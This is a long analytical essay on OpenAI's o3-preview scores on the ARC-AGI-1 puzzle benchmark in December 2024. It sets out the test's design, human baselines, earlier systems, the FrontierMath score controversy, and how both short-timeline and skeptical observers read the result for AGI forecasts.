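# OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI: how one result left both sides of the AGI timelines debate in place

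## The ARC-AGI test and what o3 scored in December 2024

ARC-AGI-1 tests abstract reasoning in AI systems with coloured-grid puzzles. The solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that a preview of its new model, o3, had scored 75.7% on the test, and 87.5% with far more computation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%. Some observers already expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches people across most cognitive work, within a decade or so, and they saw the scores as a breakthrough towards it. Skeptics thought o3 had only done well on one narrow test, at great expense, and that AGI was no nearer as a result.

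### The idea behind the puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. "AGI" was added later to distinguish it from other tests called ARC. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. They scored programs on skill at chess or video games, which developers can produce with enough training data or built-in knowledge. An observer can safely infer some general ability from a person's skill at chess, because the person had to learn the game from nothing, but a program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of its programmers.

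Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on problems that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. In his formal version, a system produces a "skill program" for each problem and is measured by how well those programs handle new situations. It gets more credit when the new situations differ greatly from the practice material, and less when it relied on a lot of prior knowledge or practice. The central definition does not include computation, although Chollet said a fuller version could include efficiency in computation, time and energy.

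"Acquiring a skill" has a narrow meaning here. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether high scores on these puzzles reflect robust competence, treats the examples inside a single puzzle as the practice and the rule the solver infers from them as the skill. Months of training beforehand do not count as acquiring a skill in this sense.

Each puzzle has at least two demonstrations, and typically three. A demonstration pairs an input grid with the output grid that the puzzle's hidden rule produces from it. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then gets a test input and has to build the missing output grid, including working out its height and width. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts, and the later competitions allow two.

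In one of Chollet's own examples, each demonstration shows an input grid with small shapes scattered over it, some of them repeated, and an output containing only the shape that appears most often. To find this rule, the solver has to see patches of coloured cells as objects and count how often each one appears. The solver might first guess that the rule picks the largest shape, or the one nearest a corner, but a second demonstration can rule out such guesses. On the test grid, the solver counts again and draws the most common shape cell for cell.

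The puzzles require no language or schooling. Chollet limited them to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small numbers can be counted and compared, and a little geometry, such as symmetry and inside versus outside. He made the puzzles by hand and gave each its own rule so that nobody could prepare for a particular one. He did not expect practice on old puzzles to raise people's scores on new ones, but said this would need to be tested.

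### Four sets of puzzles, and how people do on them

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has owned the test since 2024 and runs a yearly competition. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) divides the 1,000 puzzles into four sets. The public training set has 400 easier puzzles that show the format and introduce the core-knowledge ideas. The public evaluation set has 400 harder ones, on which researchers can check their own systems. The private set has another 100 hard puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps for competition entries that run offline on its chosen machines. The semi-private set has the last 100, for commercial models that run only on their makers' servers. It is called semi-private because ARC Prize does not publish the puzzles but has to send them to those servers to test the models. The headline o3 scores are from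 this set.

The grand prize in 2024 was $600,000 for the first team to reach 85% on the private set. Each entry had to work through all 100 puzzles in under 12 hours, on a single graphics chip and without an internet connection, and the team had to publish its code. No one won the grand prize in 2024 or 2025. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the 2025 competition used a harder set of puzzles and that the best entry scored 24%. Because o3 runs on OpenAI's servers, it was ineligible for the prize even if it passed 85%.

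Human scores depend a great deal on who takes the test. Chollet reported in 2019 that three "high-IQ" volunteers, working separately, had between them solved every puzzle. Two people later scored 97% and 98% on the original private set, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. Before 2024, the usually cited figure for an average person was about 84%, from a study that used 40 puzzles from the easier training set.

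LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, replaced that estimate with one from a much larger sample. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five puzzles each, with three attempts per puzzle and no time limit. On average, participants solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the public evaluation puzzles. With two attempts, the competition's limit for machines, the averages were 72.6% and 60.2%. About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation half dropped out, so LeGris and colleagues also calculated that the three-attempt average for that half would be 55.9% if all the missing answers were wrong and 68.9% if all were right. Of the 800 public puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each.

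"Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore mean roughly 60% for a typical paid participant or close to 100% for the testers Chollet's team picked. The 85% required for the prize falls between the two. Scores from different sets are also only loosely comparable. Chollet and colleagues concede, based on what they call anecdotal evidence, that the sets may not be equally hard for people, and the large study covered only the public sets.

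### Scores before o3

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did poorly on the test for most of its first five years. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 0% on the public evaluation set. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set in 2024.

OpenAI then released o1-preview, its first model to write a long chain of thought (reasoning text) before it answers. ARC Prize tested it with the same plain prompt it had used for GPT-4o and reported a score of 18% on the semi-private set in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to do this, scored 14%, and both models scored 21% on the public evaluation set. o1-preview took 70 hours to work through the 400 public puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

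The full o1 did better. Willison's (2024) *Live blog* of OpenAI's December broadcast describes a chart that put o1 between 25% and 32%, depending on how much effort the user requested. The same chart put o1-preview at 13%, five points below ARC Prize's own September figure, so small differences between these numbers deserve little weight. A list by Knoop puts o1 Pro, the most expensive version, at about 50%. Much of the usually quoted leap from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% had therefore already happened in the three months between o1-preview and o1 Pro, and it came with the same change in method.

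Other systems were built specifically for the test. The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner scored about 20% with a brute-force program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the demonstrations. By the end of 2023 the record on the private set was 33%. In 2024 a team called MindsAI raised it to 55.5% but chose not to publish its code, and first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. On the semi-private set, where entrants could use commercial models, Jeremy Berman led with 53.6%. Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of small Python programs for each puzzle, running them all, and keeping those that turned the demonstration inputs into the right outputs.

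Test-time training, which adjusts a model's internal weights separately for each puzzle, contributed most to the 2024 scores. The best-documented version, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a fairly small language model of 8 billion parameters. If a puzzle has four demonstrations, the system holds one out as a practice test and uses the other three as examples, then repeats this for each demonstration in turn. It makes more practice puzzles by flipping, rotating and recolouring the originals. A short round of training on these puzzles adjusts a small add-on to the model, which is used only for the puzzle being solved. The adjusted model then answers several flipped and rotated versions of the real test grid, and the two answers with the most votes become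 its two attempts.

In trials on 80 puzzles with a still smaller model, this step raised accuracy from 5% to 29%. The full system solved 53.0% of the public evaluation set, and 61.9% when combined with a program-writing system. The combined score is about what the average participant in the large human study achieved with two attempts. So by one reasonable definition, a university group's system had reached human level on the public puzzles a month before o3, but it attracted far less attention.

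On the day of the o3 announcement, ARC Prize also reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private set. It did not explain how it had pooled the entries. Chollet and colleagues had made a similar calculation for the 2020 competition and found that 49% of the private puzzles were solved by at least one team, although the best single entry solved 20%. If the 81% also counts every puzzle that any entry solved, it overstates what a combined program would have scored, because a working program must also choose which of its many answers to submit. It still suggests that low-compute methods could together solve most of the puzzles by the end of 2024.

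The organisers did not expect o3's result. In their report on the 2024 competition, they wrote that the test was still unbeaten as of 5 December, after five months and despite a $600,000 prize, and took this as strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". OpenAI announced the result fifteen days later.

### The December test

ARC Prize itself tested the model, o3-preview, at OpenAI's invitation, and Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize presented the scores during OpenAI's broadcast. OpenAI never released o3-preview. ARC Prize did two runs at OpenAI's direction, which differed in the number of samples, or complete attempts, the model made at each puzzle. It made 6 in the low-compute run and 1,024 in the high-compute run.

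The table sets the results beside the main earlier scores on the same two sets.

| System | Semi-private set (100 puzzles) | Public evaluation set (400 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview | 18% | 21% |
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | 43% | 42% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| o3-preview, low-compute run | 75.7% | 82.8% |
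| o3-preview, high-compute run | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The prompt gave the model each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, with the demonstrations first and the test input after them. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize described how 1,024 attempts per puzzle were turned into an answer. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), understood the attempts as independent runs of the same prompt, with the most common answer chosen. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI came to the same view in *OpenAI's o3* (2024), on the site Interconnects, noting that OpenAI had used a majority vote over 64 samples in its charts for o1. He also checked the idea against the amount of text generated. In the high-compute run, o3-preview produced 5.7 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) on the semi-private set. Divided by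 100 puzzles and 1,024 samples, that is about 55,000 tokens per sample, which a single model can write in one go. Chollet guessed that o3 used a more elaborate method, a guided search through possible chains of thought.

The low-compute run fits Lambert's account well. It used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles with 6 samples each, or about 56,000 tokens per sample, as one would expect if the high-compute run simply took more samples of the same kind. The public evaluation set fits less well. Token use there averaged about 46,000 per sample in the low-compute run but only 23,000 in the high-compute run, and ARC Prize did not comment on the drop. Majority voting is still the simplest explanation, but it is an inference from outside OpenAI.

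The semi-private set has only 100 puzzles, so o3's scores of 75.7% and 87.5% are not precise to a tenth of a point. (Mitchell explains that the decimals come from puzzles with more than one test grid.) If the puzzles were a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a score *p* would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). This is 4.3 percentage points for 75.7%, which gives a 95% range of roughly 67% to 84%, and 3.3 points for 87.5%, which gives a range of roughly 81% to 94%. These ranges are only a guide, because Chollet did not draw his puzzles at random.

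Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap between GPT-4o's 5% or o1's 32% and o3-preview's 75.7%. The high-compute score did pass the 85% prize threshold on this set, as is often repeated, but it does not establish that o3-preview would stay above 85% on another hundred puzzles of the same kind. The gain from extra samples looks real, because it appears on both sets and the margins of error on the 400 public puzzles, between 3 and 4 points, are too small to account for a difference of almost 9. Mitchell concluded that 100 puzzles are too few for strong conclusions.

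ARC Prize considers a result overfit, or too closely fitted to the published puzzles, when the semi-private and public scores differ by more than 10 points. The gaps for o3-preview were 7 and 4 points, within the limit, while the MIT system's gap was 15 points.

According to Willison's notes, Kamradt said on the broadcast that a model had beaten the top human result for the first time. That cannot be right as stated, because the two people who tested the private set had scored 97% and 98%. o3-preview did score well above the average paid participant, if the sets are comparable. Even with 1,024 samples, it left about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles unsolved, and ARC Prize described the unsolved ones as straightforward for humans. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, describes one in which the solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and turn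 every rectangle it crosses blue.

OpenAI did not disclose o3-preview's design or how it chose among samples. It told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles, but gave no further detail and did not provide a version without that training for comparison. ARC Prize released the prompt, the results and the model's attempts from the high-compute run, so outsiders could study the model's answers but not how it reached them.

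In April 2025, OpenAI released a model called o3 and confirmed that it was different from the preview tested in December. The public never got to use the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for chat and products, had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, and offered it with less computation than the preview had used. The released model scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low setting and 53% at medium.

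### From a score to a claim about AGI

No conclusion about AGI follows from the 87.5% score without an auxiliary assumption, which is a side assumption that links a test result to a larger claim. A reader might assume, for example, that the puzzles were new to the model, that skill at such puzzles carries over to other work, or that prices will fall.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a claim in physics cannot be tested alone, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to knowledge as a whole. Any test of a claim also tests auxiliary assumptions, because without them the claim predicts nothing in particular. If claim *H* and assumption *A* together imply a certain result, and the result fails to appear, it follows that *H* and *A* are not both true, but logic alone cannot settle which to give up.

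The claim that language models cannot cope with new problems predicts a low score on ARC-AGI-1 only if the puzzles are new to the model in the relevant sense. A skeptic who sees o3 score 87.5% can either give up the claim or question that assumption, for instance by pointing to the 300 training puzzles. Believers in early AGI faced the same choice during the years of scores near zero, and could answer that the test did not measure what mattered. Both sides can keep their main claim by rejecting an auxiliary assumption. This can be reasonable, since auxiliary assumptions are sometimes false, but each one needs checking on its own evidence.

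In 2019 Chollet proposed that a program with human-level skill at ARC would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them with the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring progress in thinking generally. One of the weaknesses he listed was that nobody had shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else. He suggested testing ARC's validity in this sense with a large statistical study of people, and by checking how useful AI systems that could solve ARC were on real tasks. The second test had to wait until such systems existed.

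## The short-timeline reading: a barrier had fallen

Observers who already expected AGI soon could accept that nobody had linked success on the puzzles to success at anything else. They argued that a barrier had fallen, because critics of language models had named an ability these models lacked and built a test for it, and a model had now done well on that test.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the claim that language models cannot handle problems unlike those in their training data. Chollet had long held this view, and ARC Prize published his explanation of it alongside the o3 scores. In his account, a language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing and, when prompted, retrieves one and runs it. With the right training data, such a model can reach any level of skill at any task, but "it cannot adapt to novelty or pick up new skills on the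 fly".

The next step in the argument is that ARC-AGI-1 tests exactly this ability. Two weeks before the announcement, Chollet and colleagues had called it "the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world" because it was designed to measure how well a system generalises to new tasks. They had set up the competition to find out whether AGI needs new ideas, as ARC Prize wrote when it named the 2024 winners.

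Then o3-preview did well on the test, and by OpenAI's description it was still a language model. *o3, Oh My*, a digest of the reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese, who called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems, and the chains of thought that reach right answers become more likely. McAleese said that OpenAI had produced o3 by doing more of this training.

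If all three steps hold, language models can acquire the ability they supposedly lacked, and one proposed barrier to AGI is gone. The argument is persuasive in large part because a critic supplied the first two steps. Chollet even accepted part of the conclusion, writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", although he credited a new kind of system rather than larger models.

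One commenter on an internet forum about AI risk argued that human labour will keep its value in the long run only if AI research stalls at some point, and that o3 had ruled out a few of the points where it might have stalled.

How much this matters depends on which barriers a person expected. Suppose someone gave a 40% chance that trouble with new problems would stop language models short of AGI, and a separate 50% chance that something else would. The chance of no barrier was 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If o3 removes the first barrier completely, that chance rises to 50%. For someone who gave the first barrier 10% and the others 90%, it rises only from 9% to 10%. Both people can agree that a barrier fell, but only the first has much reason to change their mind.

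### Three months from o1 to o3

OpenAI researchers stressed the pace of progress as much as the score. Jason Wei pointed out that o3 came only three months after o1, which he called "way faster" than the old practice of training a new, larger model every year or two. Noam Brown, who also worked on these models, wrote, "We have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue."

The three months run from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, to 20 December, when it announced o3. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as Davidad, objected that the two dates mark different stages. OpenAI announced o1 only after safety testing, but announced o3 before it. Willison wrote at the time that OpenAI was only then inviting outside researchers to begin testing o3. Mowshowitz accepted the correction and put the real gap at four to five months, which he still found "scary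 fast".

The gap is longer when measured from release to release. OpenAI released o3, in an altered form, on 16 April 2025, seven months after o1-preview. That is still faster than one to two years, so Wei's comparison holds, though less strongly. Brown's forecast is harder to support, because one interval is not enough to tell whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

Mowshowitz himself expected the next comparable jump to take substantially longer, unless o3 sped up the work on its successor. His reason was that part of the gain came from spending over $1,000 on a single puzzle, and a developer can multiply such spending only a few times before it exceeds the value of the answer. But he also thought researchers would find easy improvements because the method was new.

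### Programming and mathematics

OpenAI reported jumps on several tests at once, which made it less likely that the ARC-AGI result was a fluke of one test. On Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests and rates the contestants, OpenAI estimated o3's rating at 2,727, which would have placed it about 175th among human competitors. The median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading contest for school students, has a rating of 2,469. Under the formula behind such ratings, a contestant with that lead finishes ahead about four times in five. McAleese, who said that OpenAI had used recent contests the model had not seen, had not expected the milestone so early. However, outsiders never had the chance to check OpenAI's estimate by entering o3-preview in a contest.

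OpenAI also reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The chart that Willison described showed o3 scoring 96.7% on a qualifying exam for the United States mathematical olympiad, compared with 83.3% for o1.

Specialists were most impressed by o3's result on FrontierMath, a set of original and mostly unpublished problems that the research institute Epoch AI had introduced six weeks earlier. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least".

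Before the result, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch had recorded a median forecast that the best model would reach 25% by the end of 2025, with an 80% range of 14% to 60%. The result came about a year ahead of that median. His forecast is better evidence of surprise than most of the reactions, because he knew the problems and had committed to a number.

The 25.2% was less impressive than it seemed from Tao's comment alone, because the problems varied in difficulty. About a quarter were at the level of hard undergraduate or olympiad mathematics, half needed serious graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter resembled research. A model could in principle have reached 25% by solving only the easiest group. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that o3 had solved problems in all three groups, though he thought it probably still struggled with the hardest.

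### How the FrontierMath figure fared

McAleese had offered FrontierMath and ARC as tests "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated", meaning the problems could not have leaked into training. For FrontierMath, the guarantee depended on trusting OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI's funding of the test became known only with the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, whose solutions it would not receive. By January 2025, Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

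These disclosures don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Glazer believed that the company had reported its score accurately, but according to The Decoder, he said "Epoch can't vouch for it" before running the model on the held-back problems itself.

Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% (TechRepublic, 2025). OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. Mark Chen of OpenAI had also said on the broadcast that the figure above 25% came from "aggressive" use of inference compute, the computation used while a model answers.

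Epoch suggested three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have given the model better supporting software or more inference compute, and it had tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The later set had a harder mix of problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the shares of the three difficulty groups, from easiest to hardest, as 25%, 50% and 25% in the November 2024 version and 20%, 40% and 40% in the February 2025 version. The two easier groups each shrank to four-fifths of their former share. If problems within each group stayed equally hard, a model that scored 25.2% on the old mix would score at least 0.8 × 25.2%, or about 20%, on the new one, so the mix accounts for at most 5 of the 15 lost points. Most of the rest presumably comes from the weaker released model and from whatever extra software or compute OpenAI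 used with the preview.

A smaller model, o3-mini, showed the same pattern. OpenAI reported a score of 32%, which the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses, while Epoch's own test gave 11%. Glazer wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher scores meant, but that they might reflect extreme amounts of computation, outside tools, majority voting or some combination. He was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the models.

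In June 2026 Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones among the original three tiers. Where the stored answer was wrong, a correct solution would have counted as a failure, so the early scores may all be somewhat too low. But neither the 25% score nor the 10% score can be converted to a score on the corrected set.

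The 25% is therefore OpenAI's own result for an unreleased model, under conditions it did not fully describe. It was too high by a factor of more than two as a measure of what customers could use in 2025, but it was a better guide to where the field was heading. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored 19% on the full benchmark in 2025. In a competition on 23 of the problems, it solved 22%, while eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists averaged 19%.

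Brown had said that FrontierMath was the result that excited him most, because he thought models that mastered such problems might accelerate science broadly. Some evidence now suggests that researchers use these systems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These acknowledgements measure use and credit, but they do not show how much faster mathematics is moving.

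### Why coding might matter most

Mowshowitz thought o3 might be at AGI level in coding, though he did not think it was AGI. He wrote that of all the abilities, coding is "the one that counts most", and that if a model has it, "overall AGI likely isn't far behind".

The argument is that o3 could speed up AI research. Building a better model takes a great deal of programming, for example to run experiments and prepare training data. A model that does this well helps its makers produce the next model sooner, and the next one helps more. On this view, o3 only has to be good enough at the work that removes its other weaknesses. Mowshowitz agreed with the common criticism that models trained like o3 should do best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but strength in coding supports the argument because AI development depends on it.

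The argument is weakest where it moves from contest problems to research. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and they have known answers. One reader commented on the post that o3 was not built for messy tasks that require finding information and ignoring what is irrelevant, and that it had no long-term memory and could not keep learning. The reader thought that even a model as good as o3 in every field might leave the world years away from transformation. Another reader, a working programmer, said the models then available solved almost none of his daily problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to ordinary work than a contest is, o3 failed on 28% of the tasks. Mowshowitz's argument depends on whether o3 was good enough to speed up research substantially, which he left open.

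### How far its holders went

Some people claimed that AGI had arrived. Yana Welinder based the claim on the ARC score and later weakened it to "partial AGI". Evan Mays, a member of the OpenAI team that assesses dangerous capabilities, made the same claim and then deleted his post. Adam D'Angelo, who sat on OpenAI's board, didn't go that far but found it "wild" that "the market still isn't pricing in AGI".

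D'Angelo assumed that investors had missed something. Mowshowitz agreed, and noted that the large newspapers had barely covered the announcement. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, beat the Nasdaq index by about 3% the following Monday, then lost most of that gain. Such a small movement is equally consistent with investors overlooking a breakthrough and with their judging the result unimportant.

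Brown was among the more cautious, though he was confident about the pace of progress. He wrote that people were "overindexing" on the ARC result. He said AI has a long history of tests that supposedly required superintelligence, until a program beat them and turned out to be underwhelming. He added that Chollet and Knoop had always said that beating ARC would not imply AGI.

Other observers agreed that o3 fell well short of AGI but still thought AGI was close. One forum commenter compared o3 to a person with brain damage that impairs self-management and memory for events. The commenter thought developers could add both abilities fairly easily, since o3 was already intelligent enough to direct itself and early memory systems existed. Much of the disagreement among those who expected AGI soon was about how hard these last additions would be. Several of the most confident also worked for OpenAI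 or helped govern it, and had a stake in the result looking important.

### What the reading takes for granted

The first two assumptions in the table are enough to conclude that one barrier had fallen, but concluding that AGI is near also requires most of the others.

| Auxiliary assumption | Stated in December 2024? |
|---|---|
| The puzzles were new to the model in the sense that matters | Yes, by McAleese |
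| The score reflects reasoning about new problems | Yes, by Chollet; disputed inside OpenAI |
| Progress will continue at about the pace from o1 to o3 | Yes, by Brown and Wei |
| The cost of running such models will fall | Yes, by Mowshowitz and others |
| Skill in coding and mathematics carries over to other work, or speeds up the research that will supply the rest | Yes for coding, by Mowshowitz |
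| The remaining barriers are easier than the one that fell | By a few forum commenters; otherwise mostly left unsaid |

People who were far from hostile to o3 disputed the second assumption. Mike Bober-Irizar, who had studied how language models handle the puzzles, found that the models do much worse as the grids get larger, while people do not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon concluded that ARC is hard because of perception, not reasoning. If so, o3 may have gained many of its points by keeping track of large grids. Mowshowitz conceded that this would be a smaller general advance.

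The short-timeline reading depends most on the last assumption, which had the least support. The ARC score shows that more training and computation overcame one particular obstacle. The puzzles do not test memory, self-direction or reliability over long tasks, so the score is not evidence about those abilities. The field's record as a whole makes it reasonable to expect that those obstacles will be overcome too, but o3 adds only one case to that record.

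### The objection from earlier benchmarks

The economist Robin Hanson thought it "crazy wrong" to declare AGI each time a program reaches human level on the latest test. He wrote that the field had already seen "dozens of such metrics" and might see dozens more before AGI.

Mowshowitz conceded that there were many earlier cases. He asked o1 and Claude to list them and got 15 from one and 30 from the other. But he argued that few of those tests resembled ARC, which its author had designed to be hard to pass without general intelligence, and he doubted that dozens of tests like it were left.

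The reply has some merit. When a company chooses its own benchmark, an observer may suspect that it picked one its product was bound to beat. That suspicion is weaker here because Chollet was a critic of language models and had fixed the format years before o3 existed. But he could still have been mistaken about what his test required. He also denied that ARC was an "acid test for AGI", and he was already preparing a successor on which he expected o3 to score below 30%. The sign of AGI he proposed instead was that people would no longer be able to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

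Hanson's objection is strong against Welinder and Mays, who said that AGI had arrived, but weaker against the claim that AGI had come closer. If AI reaches AGI only at the end of a long series of tests, it will pass every test but the last without becoming AGI, whether AGI is two years away or fifty.

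## The skeptical reading: a strong score on a narrow test

Skeptics objected to what other people inferred from o3's scores, though few disputed the scores themselves. Their objections are separate enough that one can be wrong without undermining the others.

### A demonstration without outside scrutiny

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, published his objections the next day in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*. He called the best results, including those on ARC and FrontierMath, "truly impressive," but noted that OpenAI had chosen what to show and that the public could not try the model. He also recalled earlier demonstrations that had come to little. OpenAI had shown a tutor based on GPT-4o in May 2024 that, as far as he knew, was still unavailable in December, and the company's 2019 Rubik's Cube demonstration never led to anything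 the public could use.

The ARC score is a partial exception, because ARC Prize held the puzzles and ran the test. Marcus acknowledged this in his first post. In a second, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he wrote that there had been no external scientific scrutiny at all, which is too strong for ARC but fair for most of the other results. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was impressed by the score, but said in the press report *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* that nobody could judge its full significance without an open-source replication. The worry proved partly justified when Epoch tested the released o3 on FrontierMath and it scored far lower than OpenAI had reported for the preview.

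Marcus also relayed a Google DeepMind researcher's complaint about the charts. Neither OpenAI's chart nor ARC Prize's included the MIT test-time training system, which scored roughly halfway between o1 and o3, so o3's lead over the field looked larger than it was. Marcus blamed OpenAI for giving many viewers the impression that it had shown more than it had, but he did not object to the puzzles or to how ARC Prize had run the test.

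One of Marcus's inferences is weak. He argued that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it were robust across most problems, so the name was "a strong hint" of its limits. He also endorsed a reader's question about why OpenAI was still spending billions on GPT-5 if o3 was AGI. Mowshowitz replied that a company would obviously pursue both lines of work and combine them if both succeeded. Mowshowitz also rejected Marcus's suggestion that progress had been slow, since GPT-4 was only a little over two years old and several newer models clearly outperformed it.

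Marcus's argument about unfamiliar problems is stronger. He has argued since the late 1990s that neural networks perform better on problems that resemble their training data. If developers can predict what kind of problem a model will face, they can generate many practice problems of that kind, and the model may then do well on them and badly on others. Nearly everything in the broadcast was mathematics, coding or one style of puzzle, so it offered little evidence either way about open-ended tasks.

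In his second post he said that ARC does not test factuality, common sense or compositionality, which is the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. He is right about factuality, since a coloured grid contains no facts about the world to get wrong, and largely right about common sense. His claim about compositionality is more doubtful. Willison's puzzle of blue squares and rectangles, for example, requires the solver to combine two simple rules.

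Marcus wanted many people to try o3 on many kinds of task before anyone assumed it was reliable. It would be unfair to accuse him of inventing this standard after the result, because he had published criteria for AGI in 2022 and offered to bet on them. But neither of his December posts cites an earlier prediction he made about ARC, so they contain no forecast to compare with o3's score.

### Necessary for AGI, but not sufficient

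Marcus credited Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at the same university, with the point that the test should never have been called ARC-AGI. On this argument, passing is at most necessary for AGI, because a system can pass without being AGI. Melanie Mitchell had made a similar complaint about the name in mid-2024, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, where she doubted that solving ARC was the "golden ticket" to AGI.

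Passing a test that is necessary for AGI doesn't show that a system is AGI, but failing it shows that the system isn't. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (Bouchard, 2025) compares the released o3's score of about 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 60% for the average person. By this logic, that low score was stronger evidence about whether o3 was AGI than any high score on ARC-AGI-1 could be.

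A pass is still some evidence that a model is AGI. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance that a new model is AGI, and is sure that an AGI would pass. A pass raises the 1% to about 2% if a model short of AGI would pass half the time, and to about 9% if it would pass only one time in ten. So the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the test is for systems that are not AGI. The MIT group's system had already matched the average paid participant, and nobody thought it was close to AGI, which favours the 2% figure.

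Most short-timeline observers could accept all of this, because they claimed only that language models had met a requirement that had seemed out of reach. Anyone who calls passing ARC necessary agrees that it is a requirement, though someone who calls it "at most" necessary can still deny this. To settle the matter, someone would have to show how well ARC scores predict performance on other work, a study Chollet proposed in 2019.

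The blog post *Thoughts on OpenAI o3* (eregis, 2024) uses an analogy to explain why even a large jump might mean little. On a math test that only asks about the area of circles, students score close to zero or close to 100%, and a student can go from one to the other in ten minutes by learning one formula. The jump from 32% to 76% on ARC might be similar.

ARC is a broader test than that, because every puzzle has its own rule and earlier systems had scored at many levels between 5% and 55%. But a single improvement, such as the better handling of large grids that Bober-Irizar's tests pointed to, might still let a model solve many more puzzles.

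### Mitchell's three assumptions

Mitchell found o3's performance "quite amazing" but questioned whether the model had solved the puzzles by the kind of abstraction they were meant to measure. She thought three assumptions made ARC interesting: that a solver should need little or no training on such puzzles, only the few demonstrations in each one, and little computation. She took all three from Chollet's 2019 paper, although he gave the third less weight than she did.

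The winning teams in the 2024 competition broke all of them. They generated extra puzzles to train on, altered each puzzle's demonstrations to create more, and produced large numbers of candidate answers. Mitchell called this "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that large amounts of data and computation beat built-in knowledge.

The case against o3 is weaker than the case against those winners. Its training on public puzzles counted against it on the first assumption, and the many samples in the high-compute run counted against it on the third. But Mitchell saw no sign that o3 used altered puzzles or extra demonstrations, though she was not certain. As far as outsiders can tell, the model worked from the same few examples a person gets.

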